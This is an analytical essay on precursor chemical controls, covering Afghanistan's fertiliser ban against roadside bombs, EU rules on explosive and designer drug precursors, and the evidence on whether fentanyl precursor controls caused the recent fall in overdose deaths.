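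The confusion may come from two related measures. In September 2009 the Afghan government allowed foreign troops to confiscate the fertiliser. That November, Pakistan's North West Frontier Province banned ammonium nitrate, calcium ammonium nitrate and a third fertiliser in several districts near the border, according to IRIN's *'Anti-terrorist' fertilizer ban hinders farmers* (2010).

At the time of the decree, AP cited an American think tank's figure that more than 90% of homemade bombs had used ammonium nitrate. The Afghan defence ministry's figure for 2009 was 80%, which included a second fertiliser chemical. The ministry also said that until 2007 insurgents had made their bombs from munitions left over from the Soviet occupation. By 2009 such munitions accounted for only 20%. So the people the decree was aimed at had switched to fertiliser as their main input within the previous three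 years.

### Fertiliser from Pakistan

Afghanistan made almost no fertiliser, so the ban depended on stopping it at the border. An agriculture official told AP that he was confident about the north but worried about the south, where the border with Pakistan is long and the fertiliser was easy to get.

His worry proved justified four months later, when the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistani smugglers supplying Afghan bombmakers* described convoys of at least 12 trucks leaving Peshawar about twice a week. The co-owner of one trucking firm said he paid about $830 in bribes for each truck, or roughly $6 a bag. He knew of at least eight firms in the business. Pakistan already banned exports of calcium ammonium nitrate, but the border is about 1,500 miles long, and officials inspected only a small percentage of the trucks at its two main crossings.

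This was a shift in supply that took months at most, and it lasted. The share of bombs containing Pakistani fertiliser in 2011 was probably closer to two thirds than to the widely repeated figure of as many as 80%, which appears in the U.S. Army's *JIEDDO working to reverse trend for larger IEDs in Afghanistan*. GAO reports that about 80% of bombs contained homemade explosives and that more than 80% of *those* came from Pakistani fertiliser, which gives about 64% or a little more. In December 2012, nearly three years into the ban, the head of JIEDDO, the Pentagon's counter-bomb agency, gave the Senate figures that imply about 60%, so the share had hardly changed (Barbero (2012), in *Statement By Lieutenant General Michael D. Barbero*).

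The main difficulty was how little fertiliser insurgents needed. The Pentagon estimated that bombs used less than 0.1% of what Pakistan's two factories could produce. If the trucking businessman's account is accurate, his firm alone carried more in a few weeks than insurgents used in a year, so most of the smuggled fertiliser must have gone to farms. The authorities could therefore have stopped most of the smuggling and still left enough for the bombs.

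In the year to December 2012, coalition forces seized more than 341 tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, more than Barbero thought had gone into bombs that year. A US official quoted in HeraldNet's *Fertilizer smuggled into Afghanistan for bombs* said both seizures and bombs were rising "at historic rates".

One Pakistani company, the Fatima Group, made most of the region's fertiliser, so it was the obvious place to intervene. When the DEA moved against a few suppliers in 1995, American methamphetamine supply collapsed. But those suppliers had sold much of their output to traffickers, whereas Fatima sold almost all of its fertiliser to farmers and lost track of it after the sale. By late 2012 Fatima had changed little except its packaging, and Barbero told the Senate that no action by industry or government had so far had more than "minimal impact".

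That criticism may have worked. Barbero said that Fatima changed its position around February 2013 (The Washington Times, 2013). The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani fertilizer grows both Taliban bombs and Afghan crops* reports that the company stopped distributing the fertiliser in the two provinces that border Afghanistan and withdrew stock from 228 dealers. By then, insurgents were already switching to something else.

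### The move to a second chemical

Barbero's statement also reported that the use of another industrial chemical had risen for 12 months in a row. It was the main ingredient in 23% of the bombs that investigators examined, up from 13% a year earlier. Pakistani factories import this chemical legally, and insurgents bought or stole it there. By 2013 it had overtaken fertiliser, according to a press report quoted on the blog Isegoria. The new route became dominant about three years after the decree.

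In July 2012 GAO had already listed substitutes and smuggling from Afghanistan's other neighbours among the obstacles to controlling the fertiliser. Seizures were slower to reflect the switch. In 2012 troops seized about nine times as much fertiliser as the second chemical, although fertiliser bombs outnumbered the others by less than three to one. The comparison is rough because some of the seized fertiliser was probably meant for farms, but seizures alone would have made the second chemical look like a minor concern.

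The evidence that the ban caused the switch is weak. Afghanistan had also banned imports of the second chemical, so insurgents were exchanging one illegal input for another. JIEDDO's prices, as quoted by Isegoria, were $160 for a 110-pound bag of the fertiliser and $48 for the same weight of the other chemical. The ban and the seizures may have encouraged the switch if they had raised the price of fertiliser. But without earlier prices for both, nobody can tell whether the second chemical had always been cheaper and insurgents were slow to discover it. US officials also thought that insurgents had reasons other than price to prefer it. Fatima's cooperation came after a year of steady growth, so it can't have started the switch, though it may have sped up the final stage.

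If the prices are accurate, the new input was cheaper than the one it replaced. By contrast, the return to P2P left methamphetamine producers with a weaker drug for years. The Afghan restrictions may have hindered insurgents while they still depended on smuggled fertiliser, but there is no sign that the switch itself put them at a lasting disadvantage.

### What the price reports were worth

The best-known evidence that the ban hurt insurgents came from Nick Carter, a British general who commanded coalition forces in southern Afghanistan. In 2010 he said that ammonium nitrate had risen tenfold in price and other bomb components elevenfold. The Maclean's article *Taliban's explosives capacity diminished* repeated the figures and noted that they rested on anecdotal reports.

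The analyst Alec Barker, quoted in The Dish's *How Do You Know We Are Winning?* (2010), pointed out that Carter was talking about one district near Kandahar and had called the figures "by no means huge measures of success". Barker also doubted that anyone could tell whether supply or demand was moving the price. This is a serious objection. The number of bombs in the south was increasing, so the price may have risen only because demand did.

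A later claim has similar weaknesses. Lieutenant General Adrian Bradshaw, the coalition's deputy commander, said that a bomb that had cost insurgents $200 a year earlier now cost at least $600, according to Defence IQ's *Number of IED attacks down 30% as price of raw materials soar*. Even if he was right, it is unclear how much of the increase came from fertiliser. JIEDDO's figures for 2012 imply that fertiliser was only a small part of the cost of an average bomb, so a large rise in its price would have added fairly little to the total and would be unlikely to make a group cancel an attack on which it was already spending a few hundred dollars.

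### Attacks and casualties

The number of attacks is no better evidence that the ban worked. Barbero counted 9,300 bomb incidents in 2009, before the decree, and 16,800 in 2011, after it, a rise of about 80%. He reported a fall of 8% for 2012. The ban might have kept the rise smaller than it would otherwise have been, but there is no comparison country or unaffected region to check this against. The fall is hard to credit to the ban, because it first came two years after the decree, while smuggled fertiliser was still the main ingredient.

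The counts are also unreliable. In January 2013 the coalition discovered that it had left some attacks reported by Afghan forces out of its database. Once it added them, an apparent 7% fall in all insurgent attacks in 2012 became no change.

Coalition casualties from bombs eventually fell, but so did the number of soldiers at risk. US troop numbers dropped from 87,000 to about 60,000 in the year to July 2013, and the remaining troops patrolled less, according to the Star Tribune's *As US forces pull back, Afghan insurgents find new openings* (2013). By then, Afghan forces were bearing most of the violence.

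*Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) avoids part of this problem by measuring outcomes per bomb. It uses declassified US military records of 94,679 incidents from 2006 to 2014, including explosions, bombs that troops neutralised and caches of materials. Bombs were as likely to explode in 2014 as in 2006. The casualty rate per explosion did not change for coalition forces and rose slightly for Afghan forces. The United States was spending roughly $4 billion a year on research against these bombs at the time, so insurgents were evidently adapting to far more than a fertiliser ban. The study can't rule out a benefit from the ban, because a shortage of ingredients would mainly reduce the number of bombs, which per-bomb measures don't capture.

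### The cost to farmers

The ban hurt farmers, whether or not it hindered the insurgents. Safi (2011), in *Fertiliser Ban Hits Afghan Farmers*, interviewed growers in Kapisa province. One said his output of dried plums had fallen from 420 kg a year to 70 kg. Another harvested four tons of wheat, down from 11. A merchant who normally exported three tons of prunes a year to India exported just over one. A lecturer at an agricultural institute in the next province thought the crops' symptoms pointed to a lack of nitrogen.

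The head of the provincial agriculture department rejected the farmers' complaints, saying he saw no effect on output and suggesting that pests were to blame. He had an interest in defending the policy, just as the farmers had an interest in compensation, and a handful of interviews after one harvest can't show who was right. But a ministry spokesman promised research into the damage, and compensation if the ban had caused it.

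Sources also disagree about whether farmers had a good alternative. Afghan and US officials recommended urea, another nitrogen fertiliser, and the Afghan agriculture ministry said it suited the country's soils better. But a researcher at Pakistan's National Fertilizer Development Centre told The Christian Science Monitor that urea was less suitable in the border areas, where fields depend on rain and crops can't make good use of it. Urea had also cost more than the banned fertiliser before the ban. Both sides could be right, since irrigated and rain-fed land need different fertilisers, but the national ban covered both.

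Some farmers could grow opium instead, which the government liked even less. Opium fetched a good price, and traders supplied fertiliser on credit to people who grew it. Dakota Wood, a retired Marine officer quoted in USA Today's *U.S., Afghan Seizures Make Bombmaking Harder* (2010), noted that officials were urging farmers to grow ordinary crops while taking away the fertiliser they used to grow them. On the Pakistani side of the border, IRIN found two men leading donkeys up a hillside to avoid an army checkpoint, carrying banned fertiliser they hoped to sell to farmers.

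Pakistan could have dealt with the problem at its source by converting the factories to urea. The agriculture ministry's spokesman told the Los Angeles Times in 2010 that this would cost the manufacturer "hundreds of thousands of dollars". That seems far too low for a chemical plant, but even a hundred times as much would have been much less than the American research budget. Conversion would not have stopped the move to the second chemical, though, and would have left farmers on dry land worse off.

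### Rules that cover many ingredients

US domestic policy also began by focusing on a single chemical. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate. The department proposed a rule in 2011 but had not completed it by 2018, when the US National Academies published *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals*. The study, which the department had requested, ranked a range of chemicals by priority. It recommended concentrating on retail sales, including online sales, where existing US rules were weakest. It also compared a ban on sales to private buyers with licensing and record-keeping, and called for a fuller analysis of costs before the government chose among them.

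The European Union had already taken the broader approach. Its 2013 regulation, which applied from September 2014, barred the public from buying several chemicals above set concentrations, though governments could make exceptions by licensing or registering buyers. Anyone could still buy the chemicals on a second, longer list, but sellers had to report suspicious purchases. Terrorists nevertheless used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016. A 2019 regulation replaced the first in February 2021. It ended the registration option, gave sellers 24 hours to report a suspicious purchase and extended duties to online marketplaces. It also lets a member state restrict an unlisted chemical on its own territory if there are good grounds for suspicion, so a new substitute stays freely on sale for less time.

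The 2019 regulation differs most clearly from Afghanistan's approach in how it treats fertiliser. It restricts ammonium nitrate for the general public but lets farmers buy it as professional users. Calcium ammonium nitrate is on the second list, so sellers watch for suspicious buyers but nobody has to stop using it. These rules spare farmers most of the burden that Afghan growers described, but they rely on sellers who can tell a farmer from an impostor and police who follow up the sellers' reports, neither of which existed along the Afghan border.

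The regulation required the European Commission to evaluate it by February 2026. Measuring its effect on attacks is even harder than it was in Afghanistan, because bombings in Europe are so rare that a few more or fewer plots would change the trend. The number of suspicious purchases reported is not a substitute measure, since it rises when sellers become more attentive. Court records of failed plots would be more informative, because they can show whether someone who could not buy a restricted chemical gave up, looked for another one or drew police attention while trying.

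## Designer precursors and the move to listing whole chemical families, 2010 to 2026

Since about 2010, producers of amphetamine, methamphetamine and MDMA (ecstasy) in Europe have got around controls by using close chemical relatives of listed precursors. By 2023 these designer precursors made up about 90% of the key precursors (those containing the drug's core molecule) that EU authorities seized, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025). Seizures of a designer precursor usually collapsed after the EU listed it, but a replacement followed, and by 2020 replacements were appearing before the listing or soon after it. The UN and the EU have therefore begun to list related chemicals together, including some that nobody has yet seized.

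### How a list of names invites near relatives

A list of named chemicals is easy to apply, because a company can check its catalogue against it and a customs officer knows what to stop. But the list doesn't cover a slightly different chemical, even if that chemical's only practical use is to make a drug. EU law imposes no binding duties for unlisted chemicals. Its "catch-all clause" lets member states act against suspicious shipments of them, but only a few states have adopted the necessary national rules, and officers struggle to prove what an unfamiliar chemical is for. For imports and exports, the clause provides for refusing a shipment but not for seizing it.

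Lawmakers distinguish several kinds of unlisted chemical. A pre-precursor can be made into a controlled precursor and may be an ordinary industrial product, such as phenylacetic acid. A designer precursor has no known legitimate use outside research and is made only because the law controls closely related chemicals. A masked precursor is a controlled precursor that has been converted into an unlisted chemical and can later be converted back.

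The terms "designer precursor", "pre-precursor" and "masked precursor" overlap. APAAN, the first designer precursor the EU listed, is also a pre-precursor of P2P, which European officials call BMK. The EU's definition of a designer precursor also covers masked precursors.

Whether a chemical has a legitimate use matters most for the law, because restricting an industrial pre-precursor burdens every company that relies on it. Hardly any company needs designer precursors. From 2018 to 2022, EU companies declared about 70 kg of legal use of them a year, or 0.002% of the legal use of all chemicals in the EU's strictest category.

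Producers who switch to designer precursors have to turn them back into the controlled ones, often in separate laboratories, which means more work and more chemical waste. After that, production continues as before, so the change is much smaller than Mexican producers' move from ephedrine to P2P, and closer to a supply shift. Nobody seems to have measured the added cost, but producers would hardly rely on designer precursors so heavily if it were large.

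### Listings and replacements since 2010

The table lists the main designer precursors by the short names EU officials use. The years come from the European Commission's assessment and its annexes.

| Chemical | Drug | First seen | EU listing | Delay | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAAN | Amphetamine, methamphetamine | Around 2010 | 2013 | About 3 years | APAA, prominent by 2018 |
| APAA | Amphetamine, methamphetamine | 2013 | 2020 | 7 years | MAPA, already in use before the listing |
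| MAPA | Amphetamine, methamphetamine | Before 2020 | 2020 | Unclear | EAPA, first seized in 2020 |
| EAPA | Amphetamine, methamphetamine | 2020 | 2022 | 2 years | DEPAPD, which the EU listed soon afterwards |
| PMK glycidic acid and PMK methyl glycidate | MDMA | 2013 | 2020 | 7 years | MAMDPA, first seized in 2021 |
| MAMDPA | MDMA | 2021 | 2022 | 1 year | Unclear |

Some of these dates are approximate. The starting date for APAAN is the year designer precursors in general first appeared. For APAA, the main report gives 2018 as the year it emerged, while the annexes imply it had been circulating since 2013. Both could be right if traffickers used only small amounts at first. The documents also differ on whether the 2020 listings date from July or from late in the year, probably because the European Commission adopted the rule some months before it took effect.

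The EU became much faster at listing precursors, but producers also became faster at replacing them. After the EU listed APAAN, APAA took about five years to become prominent. By 2020, traffickers expected the EU to list APAA and moved to MAPA before it did. The EU listed both that year, and police also seized EAPA for the first time. An even closer pair appeared among the MDMA precursors, where the EU listed PMK methyl glycidate in 2020 and had to list PMK ethyl glycidate two years later.

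Slow procedure explains only a small part of the longest delays. In the annexes, the European Commission estimates that listing a chemical takes 10 to 17 months, including public consultation, notice to trading partners and two months for the European Parliament and the Council to object. That is at most about a fifth of the seven years that APAA circulated. For most of that time, the EU had apparently not started the procedure, perhaps because the quantities were still small. Shortening the procedure is worthwhile, but starting it sooner would help more.

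### What happened after each listing

Listing drove most of these chemicals out of the trade. Authorities seized 57,000 kg of APAA before its listing and 62 kg in the three years after. For PMK methyl glycidate, the figures were 44,000 kg and 50 kg. Across nine designer precursors, the number of seizures roughly halved, while the volume fell to 9% of its earlier level within three years. Since listing by itself tends to raise seizures, such a large fall is fairly good evidence that traffickers were moving less of these chemicals.

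Early listing also seems to have stopped some chemicals from becoming established. Authorities no longer seized any EAPA in 2023, a year after its listing, and they seized only about 500 kg of MAMDPA, nearly a tenth of the 2021 figure.

Some chemicals, however, kept turning up after they were listed. Police still find APAAN more than a decade after its listing, which the European Commission attributes to false labelling. BMK glycidic acid also remained widely available after the EU listed it in 2020. It was not yet under international control, whereas the UN had listed APAA and the two PMK chemicals in 2019 and MAPA in 2020. An EU listing evidently does more when countries outside the EU restrict the same chemical, so the EU's listings can't explain all of the falls after 2020.

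Total seizures of designer precursors show a less favourable trend. They fell from 53 tonnes in 2013, the year the EU listed APAAN, to 7 tonnes in 2015, but reached 70 tonnes in 2018. After the 2020 listings they fell from 36 tonnes that year to 17 in 2021, then rose to 41 in 2022 and 131 in 2023. If seizures are a fair guide to supply, the switching lag shortened from about five years to two. They may not be, since enforcement varies and the pandemic disrupted trade in 2020 and 2021. But the record total in 2023, three years after the EU's largest round of listings, makes a lasting shortage unlikely.

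The seizures are also small compared with the market. In 2022 EU authorities seized enough key precursors to make between 7 and 20 tonnes of drugs in the amphetamine group, while people in the EU consumed an estimated 90 tonnes. Producers in the EU also export, so the seized share of their supplies was probably smaller. The European Commission says it can't quantify the effect of precursor rules on public health, so nobody knows whether the listings reduced drug use even temporarily.

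### From single names to families

INCB moved towards families first on its non-binding surveillance list, where "extended definitions" cover common relatives of the chemicals it names. In 2022 the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs called for stronger action against designer precursors, and in March 2024 it applied the idea to the binding tables. Of the 18 chemicals it approved that month, 16 were closely related stimulant precursors. (The other two were fentanyl precursors.)

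Most of the 16 had never turned up in a seizure. According to the European Commission, they therefore did not meet the convention's requirement for evidence of use in illegal manufacture, yet every member of the UN commission voted to list them. The unanimous vote makes a legal challenge unlikely, but listing chemicals without such evidence now rests on agreement among governments rather than on the wording of the treaty. A government that disliked a future proposal could reasonably object that the evidence was missing.

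Strictly, the UN still listed 16 separate names. Some countries have gone further and written whole families into law. The United States lists certain core chemicals together with whole families of their relatives. Canada covers relatives in general, not just particular families. In September 2024 China, which other governments regard as a source of designer precursors, listed one family of relatives of BMK glycidic acid and PMK glycidic acid. China's rule may matter more to European producers than a European one, because it applies where much of the supply starts.

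The EU has meanwhile kept adding chemicals to its control list. In 2024 it listed more related chemicals before anyone had evidence of their illegal use, and 22 of the 28 national authorities surveyed welcomed this. Regulation 2026/314 added nine more chemicals from 18 September 2026.

### The proposed EU ban

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new regulation on drug precursors, COM(2025) 747. It would merge the EU's two existing laws, one on trade within the EU and one on trade with other countries (Bąkowski, 2026, *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*, European Parliament briefing).

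EU law currently puts designer precursors in the same category as key precursors that industry uses, and anyone who handles them needs a licence. The European Commission's preferred option would create a separate category for designer precursors and ban them by default. A laboratory that wanted a small quantity for research would notify the authorities, and anyone who needed more would apply for a licence.

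The option would cover between 110 and 200 chemicals, which the EU could define by name, as a family within stated limits, or by a chemical formula with permitted variations. No country has yet used formulas for drug precursors, though two member states use them for new psychoactive drugs. An urgent listing could take effect without waiting for the two-month objection period. Member states would also have to implement the catch-all clause for external trade.

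Two committees of the European Parliament backed a version of the proposal by 85 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). Their version keeps the ban and the safeguards for research, and would also make online marketplaces check that sellers have authorisation before a listing goes live. The European Commission had considered making platforms more accountable but dropped the idea because it conflicted with the EU's general law on online services.

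The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its own position at about the same time (Cuomo, *Consiglio UE*, 2026). In early December, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal, according to *BE-ja shtrëngon kontrollet mbi kimikatet që prodhojnë drogë, ndalohen prekursorët ‘dizajner’* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë. Both institutions still had to formally adopt the text before it could become law.

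### What a family listing closes and leaves open

Listing a whole chemical family removes the easiest replacements all at once. When the law lists chemicals by name, a trafficker who loses one can order its nearest relative, which takes much the same skill and equipment to use. If the law already covers that relative, the trafficker has to find a less similar chemical and a supplier willing to make it. This should make switching slower and harder, much as Germany's steering-lock rule left thieves no easy alternative because it covered all cars.

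Estimates of how much longer the lag would be are very uncertain. The European Commission expects a ban to cut trafficking in designer and other unlisted precursors by about 60% for at least two years. It bases this on the period after the 2020 listings, when seizures of amphetamine and methamphetamine precursors reportedly fell from about 10 tonnes a quarter to 2 tonnes by 2022. But its own figures for 2022 show seizures of 25.6 tonnes of designer precursors for these drugs, an average of more than 6 tonnes a quarter, so the 2-tonne figure can only describe a low point. The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, asked for a better explanation of the 60% estimate. The Commission added caveats but kept the number.

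It also applied the same 60% to a stricter option that would cover 300 to 400 chemicals. If a ban on a wider family is harder to get around, the stricter option should do better, unless authorities can't enforce the longer list. The European Commission does see a risk of weaker enforcement, but the identical estimates suggest it had little evidence on how the breadth of a ban affects trafficking.

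Producers would still have some alternatives under either option, because they may find a more distantly related chemical that falls outside a listed family. For some families, the European Commission's experts could not draw a boundary that would exclude chemicals with legal uses. A successful ban could also make the remaining production more polluting, since using more distantly related chemicals may create more toxic waste. Belgium and the Netherlands already spend an estimated €5.7 million on cleaning up dumped waste from synthetic drug production.

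Producers can also go back to older precursors. EU authorities seized 14 tonnes of traditional key precursors in 2023, about twice as much as in 2022. Companies sent only 324 reports of suspicious transactions that year, while authorities made about 1,900 seizures of traditional precursors that traffickers had diverted from legal trade. A ban on designer precursors does not directly prevent this diversion. Outside Europe, some methamphetamine producers have returned to ephedrine since controls on P2P chemicals tightened.

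Enforcement may be a bigger obstacle than the wording of the law. Customs officers identify many chemicals with handheld scanners that compare a sample with a library of known substances, and a chemical that nobody has seized before may not be in the library. Authorities also complain of a shortage of reference samples. Better targeting of inspections can help even without a new listing. In March 2024, a shared EU system for assessing the risk of incoming cargo led to the seizure of 2.5 tonnes of designer precursors at Liège airport.

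### The burden on companies and authorities

Very few companies trade in designer precursors, so the main cost to industry is checking catalogues. Most companies search by each chemical's standard registry number. A family has no such number, so someone with chemical training has to work out which products belong to it. One major industry organisation warned the European Commission of "legal uncertainty and exorbitant compliance costs".

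Companies object more to unclear definitions than to the ban itself. In the European Commission's survey, 35 of 70 companies supported an outright ban and 6 opposed it. Research firms are particularly interested in the exemption for small quantities. One distributor that supplies pharmaceutical laboratories said its transactions seldom exceeded 10 milligrams.

The official estimate of the checking cost is probably too low. Companies reported that a check takes one or two hours if a chemical has a registry number and 7 to 12 hours if it does not, but the European Commission assumed 1.5 hours for every chemical in the ban. It multiplied this by 120 new chemicals, 1,200 companies and a wage of €35.65 an hour to get a one-off cost of €7.7 million. If every check took 7 to 12 hours, the cost would be €36 million to €62 million. The true cost should lie in between, because some of the chemicals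 will have numbers and an expert can check several members of a family together. Software can also search by chemical structure, and the EU's drugs agency could offer a free tool to small companies.

An industry of this size could bear even the highest figure. The whole proposal should reduce administrative costs by €25.27 million a year, according to the European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*, so it would recover €62 million in about two and a half years. But those savings come mostly from digital licences and less reporting, which the EU could introduce without banning any chemical families. The savings are therefore a reason to pass the whole package, but they don't show that the ban itself is worth its cost.

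Member states want a broader approach but disagree about how broad. Of 27 national authorities, 20 considered the current method unfit for designer precursors, and one complained that criminals "remain various years ahead of authorities". Yet only 6 wanted to list chemical relatives as widely as possible, while 13 wanted a limited extension or none. Authorities expected a ban to raise their enforcement costs by 10% to 50% and worried that they could not enforce a rule against substances they could not clearly identify. But one country that had already banned certain designer precursors under national law feared that an EU listing would weaken its controls.

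These objections are reasons to define families with narrow, explicit limits and publish a list of examples, which is roughly what the preferred option does. Such definitions will leave some related chemicals uncontrolled. But broader ones that companies and customs officers can't apply would burden honest traders without doing much more to stop traffickers.

Critics of drug control are almost absent from the consultation. The European Commission's consultants invited drug policy NGOs for interviews, but the NGOs declined, citing their limited knowledge of the technical side of the law. The assessment cites Blemings and Scott Cunningham's argument that precursor controls bring temporary gains and permanent costs. That argument is weaker here than for cold medicine, because no patient needs a designer precursor. It still applies to screening, which companies must continue after traffickers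 have abandoned a family. The EU could reduce this work by removing old families from the list, but traffickers might then start using them again.

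## Fentanyl precursors, 2016 to 2026

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid up to 100 times as potent as morphine. Since 2016 governments have restricted more and more of its precursors, and producers have switched to others or kept using the restricted ones. Yet American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, fell by almost half between 2023 and 2025. If a shortage of precursors caused much of that fall, it probably saved more lives than any earlier precursor shortage. But China's main precursor listings came too late to have started the fall, and researchers disagree about how much a shortage contributed.

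### From the finished drug to its precursors

The table shows the main controls adopted by Canada, China and the UN commission. The Canadian dates come from Health Canada's *New and emerging drug threats in Canada*, and most of the Chinese dates come from Liu's congressional testimony, *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (2026).

| Date | Authority | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Canada | Six precursor entries |
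| 2017 | UN | Two precursors |
| May 2019 | Canada | Close relatives of the main precursors |
| May 2019 | China | All fentanyl-type drugs, as one class |
| 2022 | UN | Three more precursors |
| September 2022 | Canada | One more precursor |
| March 2024 | UN | Two more precursors |
| September 2024 | China | The three precursors from the UN's 2022 listing |
| September 2024 | Canada | Two more precursors |
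| July 2025 | China | The two precursors from the UN's 2024 listing |
| November 2025 | China | Exports of 13 chemicals to North America, by permit |
| May 2026 | China | The same, for 16 chemicals |
| September 2026 | China | The same, for 18 chemicals |

Before 2019, much of North America's illicit fentanyl came ready-made from China. In May 2019, China began controlling fentanyl drugs as a class defined by chemical structure, which also covered variants that nobody had sold yet. Customs seizures of fentanyl shipped directly from China fell from over 116 kg in 2017 to less than 200 g in 2019, according to *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care*. Most of this fall must have come before the control took effect. China had promised the control in December 2018, which gave sellers some warning, and the trade may already have been moving elsewhere.

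Traffickers then imported precursors instead of the finished drug. Mexican groups bought them from Chinese companies and made fentanyl for the American market, while Canadian groups set up their own laboratories. Health Canada counts 52 fentanyl laboratories and related sites between 2018 and 2024, of which 35 made the drug from precursors. Users still got the same drug, but from producers closer to home.

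China took about two and a half years to put the UN's 2022 precursor listings into its own law, and 16 months for the 2024 listings. It has expanded its list of chemicals that need export permits much faster, adding to it after six months and again four months later. Associated Press' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) links the first two permit lists to meetings between Trump and Xi, and the third came days before another meeting. Beijing can evidently act quickly when it wants something from Washington. Liu warns that a longer list proves little until it leads to refused permits, seizures and prosecutions.

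### How quickly replacements appeared

Health Canada's laboratories count how often they identify each precursor in the samples that police and health officials send them. The next table groups those counts by the date Canada controlled each chemical.

| Controlled in Canada | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By May 2019 | 10 | 26 | 119 | 159 | 109 | 46 |
| September 2022 | 0 | 27 | 39 | 10 | 14 | 8 |
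| September 2024 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 18 |
| No date given | 4 | 4 | 47 | 62 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 14 | 58 | 205 | 235 | 140 | 88 |

After Canada extended its controls in May 2019, an unlisted precursor appeared in 2020 and made up almost half of that year's identifications, which suggests a lag of 7 to 20 months. Canada listed that chemical in September 2022, and another became prominent in 2024, 16 to 28 months later. Producers may have begun looking for a replacement before the Canadian listing, because the UN had voted to restrict the first chemical in March 2022 and identifications of it dropped sharply that year.

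These lags are rough. The numbers are so small that one large raid could change a year's pattern, and the counts can't show that producers used one chemical in place of another.

Many producers apparently never needed to replace controlled chemicals. From 2021 to 2024, about two thirds of the identifications were of chemicals that Canada already controlled, nearly all of them since 2016 or earlier. Canadian producers seem to have obtained these chemicals illegally, much as Colombian cocaine producers kept using permanganate.

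The lag after China's listings is harder to estimate because Canada's counts end four months after the September 2024 listing took effect. Chinese police seized 27.7 tonnes of unlisted precursor chemicals between the start of 2025 and May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China tightens control over orphine-related substances* (2026). A substantial trade in unlisted chemicals therefore existed within 20 months of the listing, but without earlier figures it is unclear whether the listing created that trade or police had only begun to look for it.

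### Evidence of a shortage from mid-2023

American deaths involving synthetic opioids fell 34%, from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024. The provisional estimate for 2025 is about 38,000. This decline is the best reason to doubt that precursor controls always fail. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues argue in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Science, 2026) that a major disruption of the fentanyl trade helped cause the decline, and that Chinese government actions may have caused the disruption.

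Dealers who run short of a drug often dilute it instead of raising the price. *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the average purity of the fentanyl powder the DEA tested peaked at roughly 25% in early 2023 and fell to about 11% by the end of 2024. American forensic laboratories reported 37% fewer fentanyl seizures in the second half of 2024 than in the first half of 2023. Fentanyl was a political priority throughout, which makes reduced police effort a less likely explanation for the drop in seizures.

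Users also complained of a shortage. Vangelov and Reuter, in *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, searched a fentanyl forum on Reddit for the word "drought". It appeared in 18 of 13,682 threads between January 2020 and June 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 threads between July 2023 and October 2024. The share of threads using the word rose about 27-fold. Reddit users aren't typical of people who use fentanyl, and a word can spread by imitation. But the moderators banned posts about shortages for part of that time, so the count probably understates the complaints.

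The comparison with Canada is the most original part of the argument. American fentanyl comes mainly from Mexico, while Canadian traffickers largely make their own, but both supplies depend on Chinese precursors. Canadian opioid deaths began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, which a disruption confined to Mexico or the US border would not be expected to cause. Health Canada's precursor counts fell by 63% between 2022 and 2024, which also fits the argument.

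Canada's opioid deaths fell by 17% in 2024, according to the Manhattan Institute, while American opioid deaths fell by 32%. A shared shortage could have affected the United States more, or something else may also have been reducing deaths there.

### What China did, and when

Deaths began to fall in mid-2023, more than a year before China's first precursor listing in the table. That listing and the next may have prolonged the fall, but they can't have started it. The UN's 2022 listings came before the fall, but China, the main source of the chemicals, had not yet put them into its own law.

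Enforcement against sellers is a more plausible cause of the fall in deaths than the lists, but its timing also fits poorly. China and the United States agreed on a joint crackdown at a summit in November 2023. Chinese authorities then arrested about 300 people, and China's embassy says the government closed 286 companies between October 2023 and August 2025. All of this came months after deaths started to fall. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026), Keith Humphreys, a co-author of the Science paper, suggests that China may have begun its crackdown before announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution replies that relations were tense at the time and that Beijing would have wanted to publicise any enforcement. Her objection seems stronger unless evidence emerges of earlier arrests or closures.

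American prosecutors may also have frightened Chinese sellers without Beijing's help. In June 2023 the US Department of Justice charged three Chinese chemical companies and five of their employees over fentanyl precursors. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but it is unclear whether charges against three companies would deter the rest of a large industry.

There is better evidence that precursors were scarce by 2024. That year's fall in purity was consistent with signs that many Mexican producers were having trouble getting some key chemicals, according to a DEA assessment quoted by Columbia Gorge News. The DEA also found that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of foreign customers. An employee of a chemical company in Hubei province told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some firms had left the business after 2023. The employee said their own company still sold controlled chemicals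 abroad and that it was "not much trouble to do that".

Something other than Chinese enforcement could have started the decline in mid-2023, and enforcement could then have deepened it after the summit. Dasgupta (2026), in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, reports that the decline was steepest in every region of the United States in 2024, when enforcement should have had the most effect.

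### The dispute over purity

The most detailed published criticism concerns the purity figures. *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) compares DEA's national purity series with fentanyl death rates in four regions, over one period when purity doubled and another when it fell by more than half.

| Region | Deaths while purity rose (July 2022 to September 2023) | Deaths while purity fell (October 2023 to September 2024) |
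|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

If purity determined deaths, deaths should have risen everywhere in the first period. They rose only in the West.

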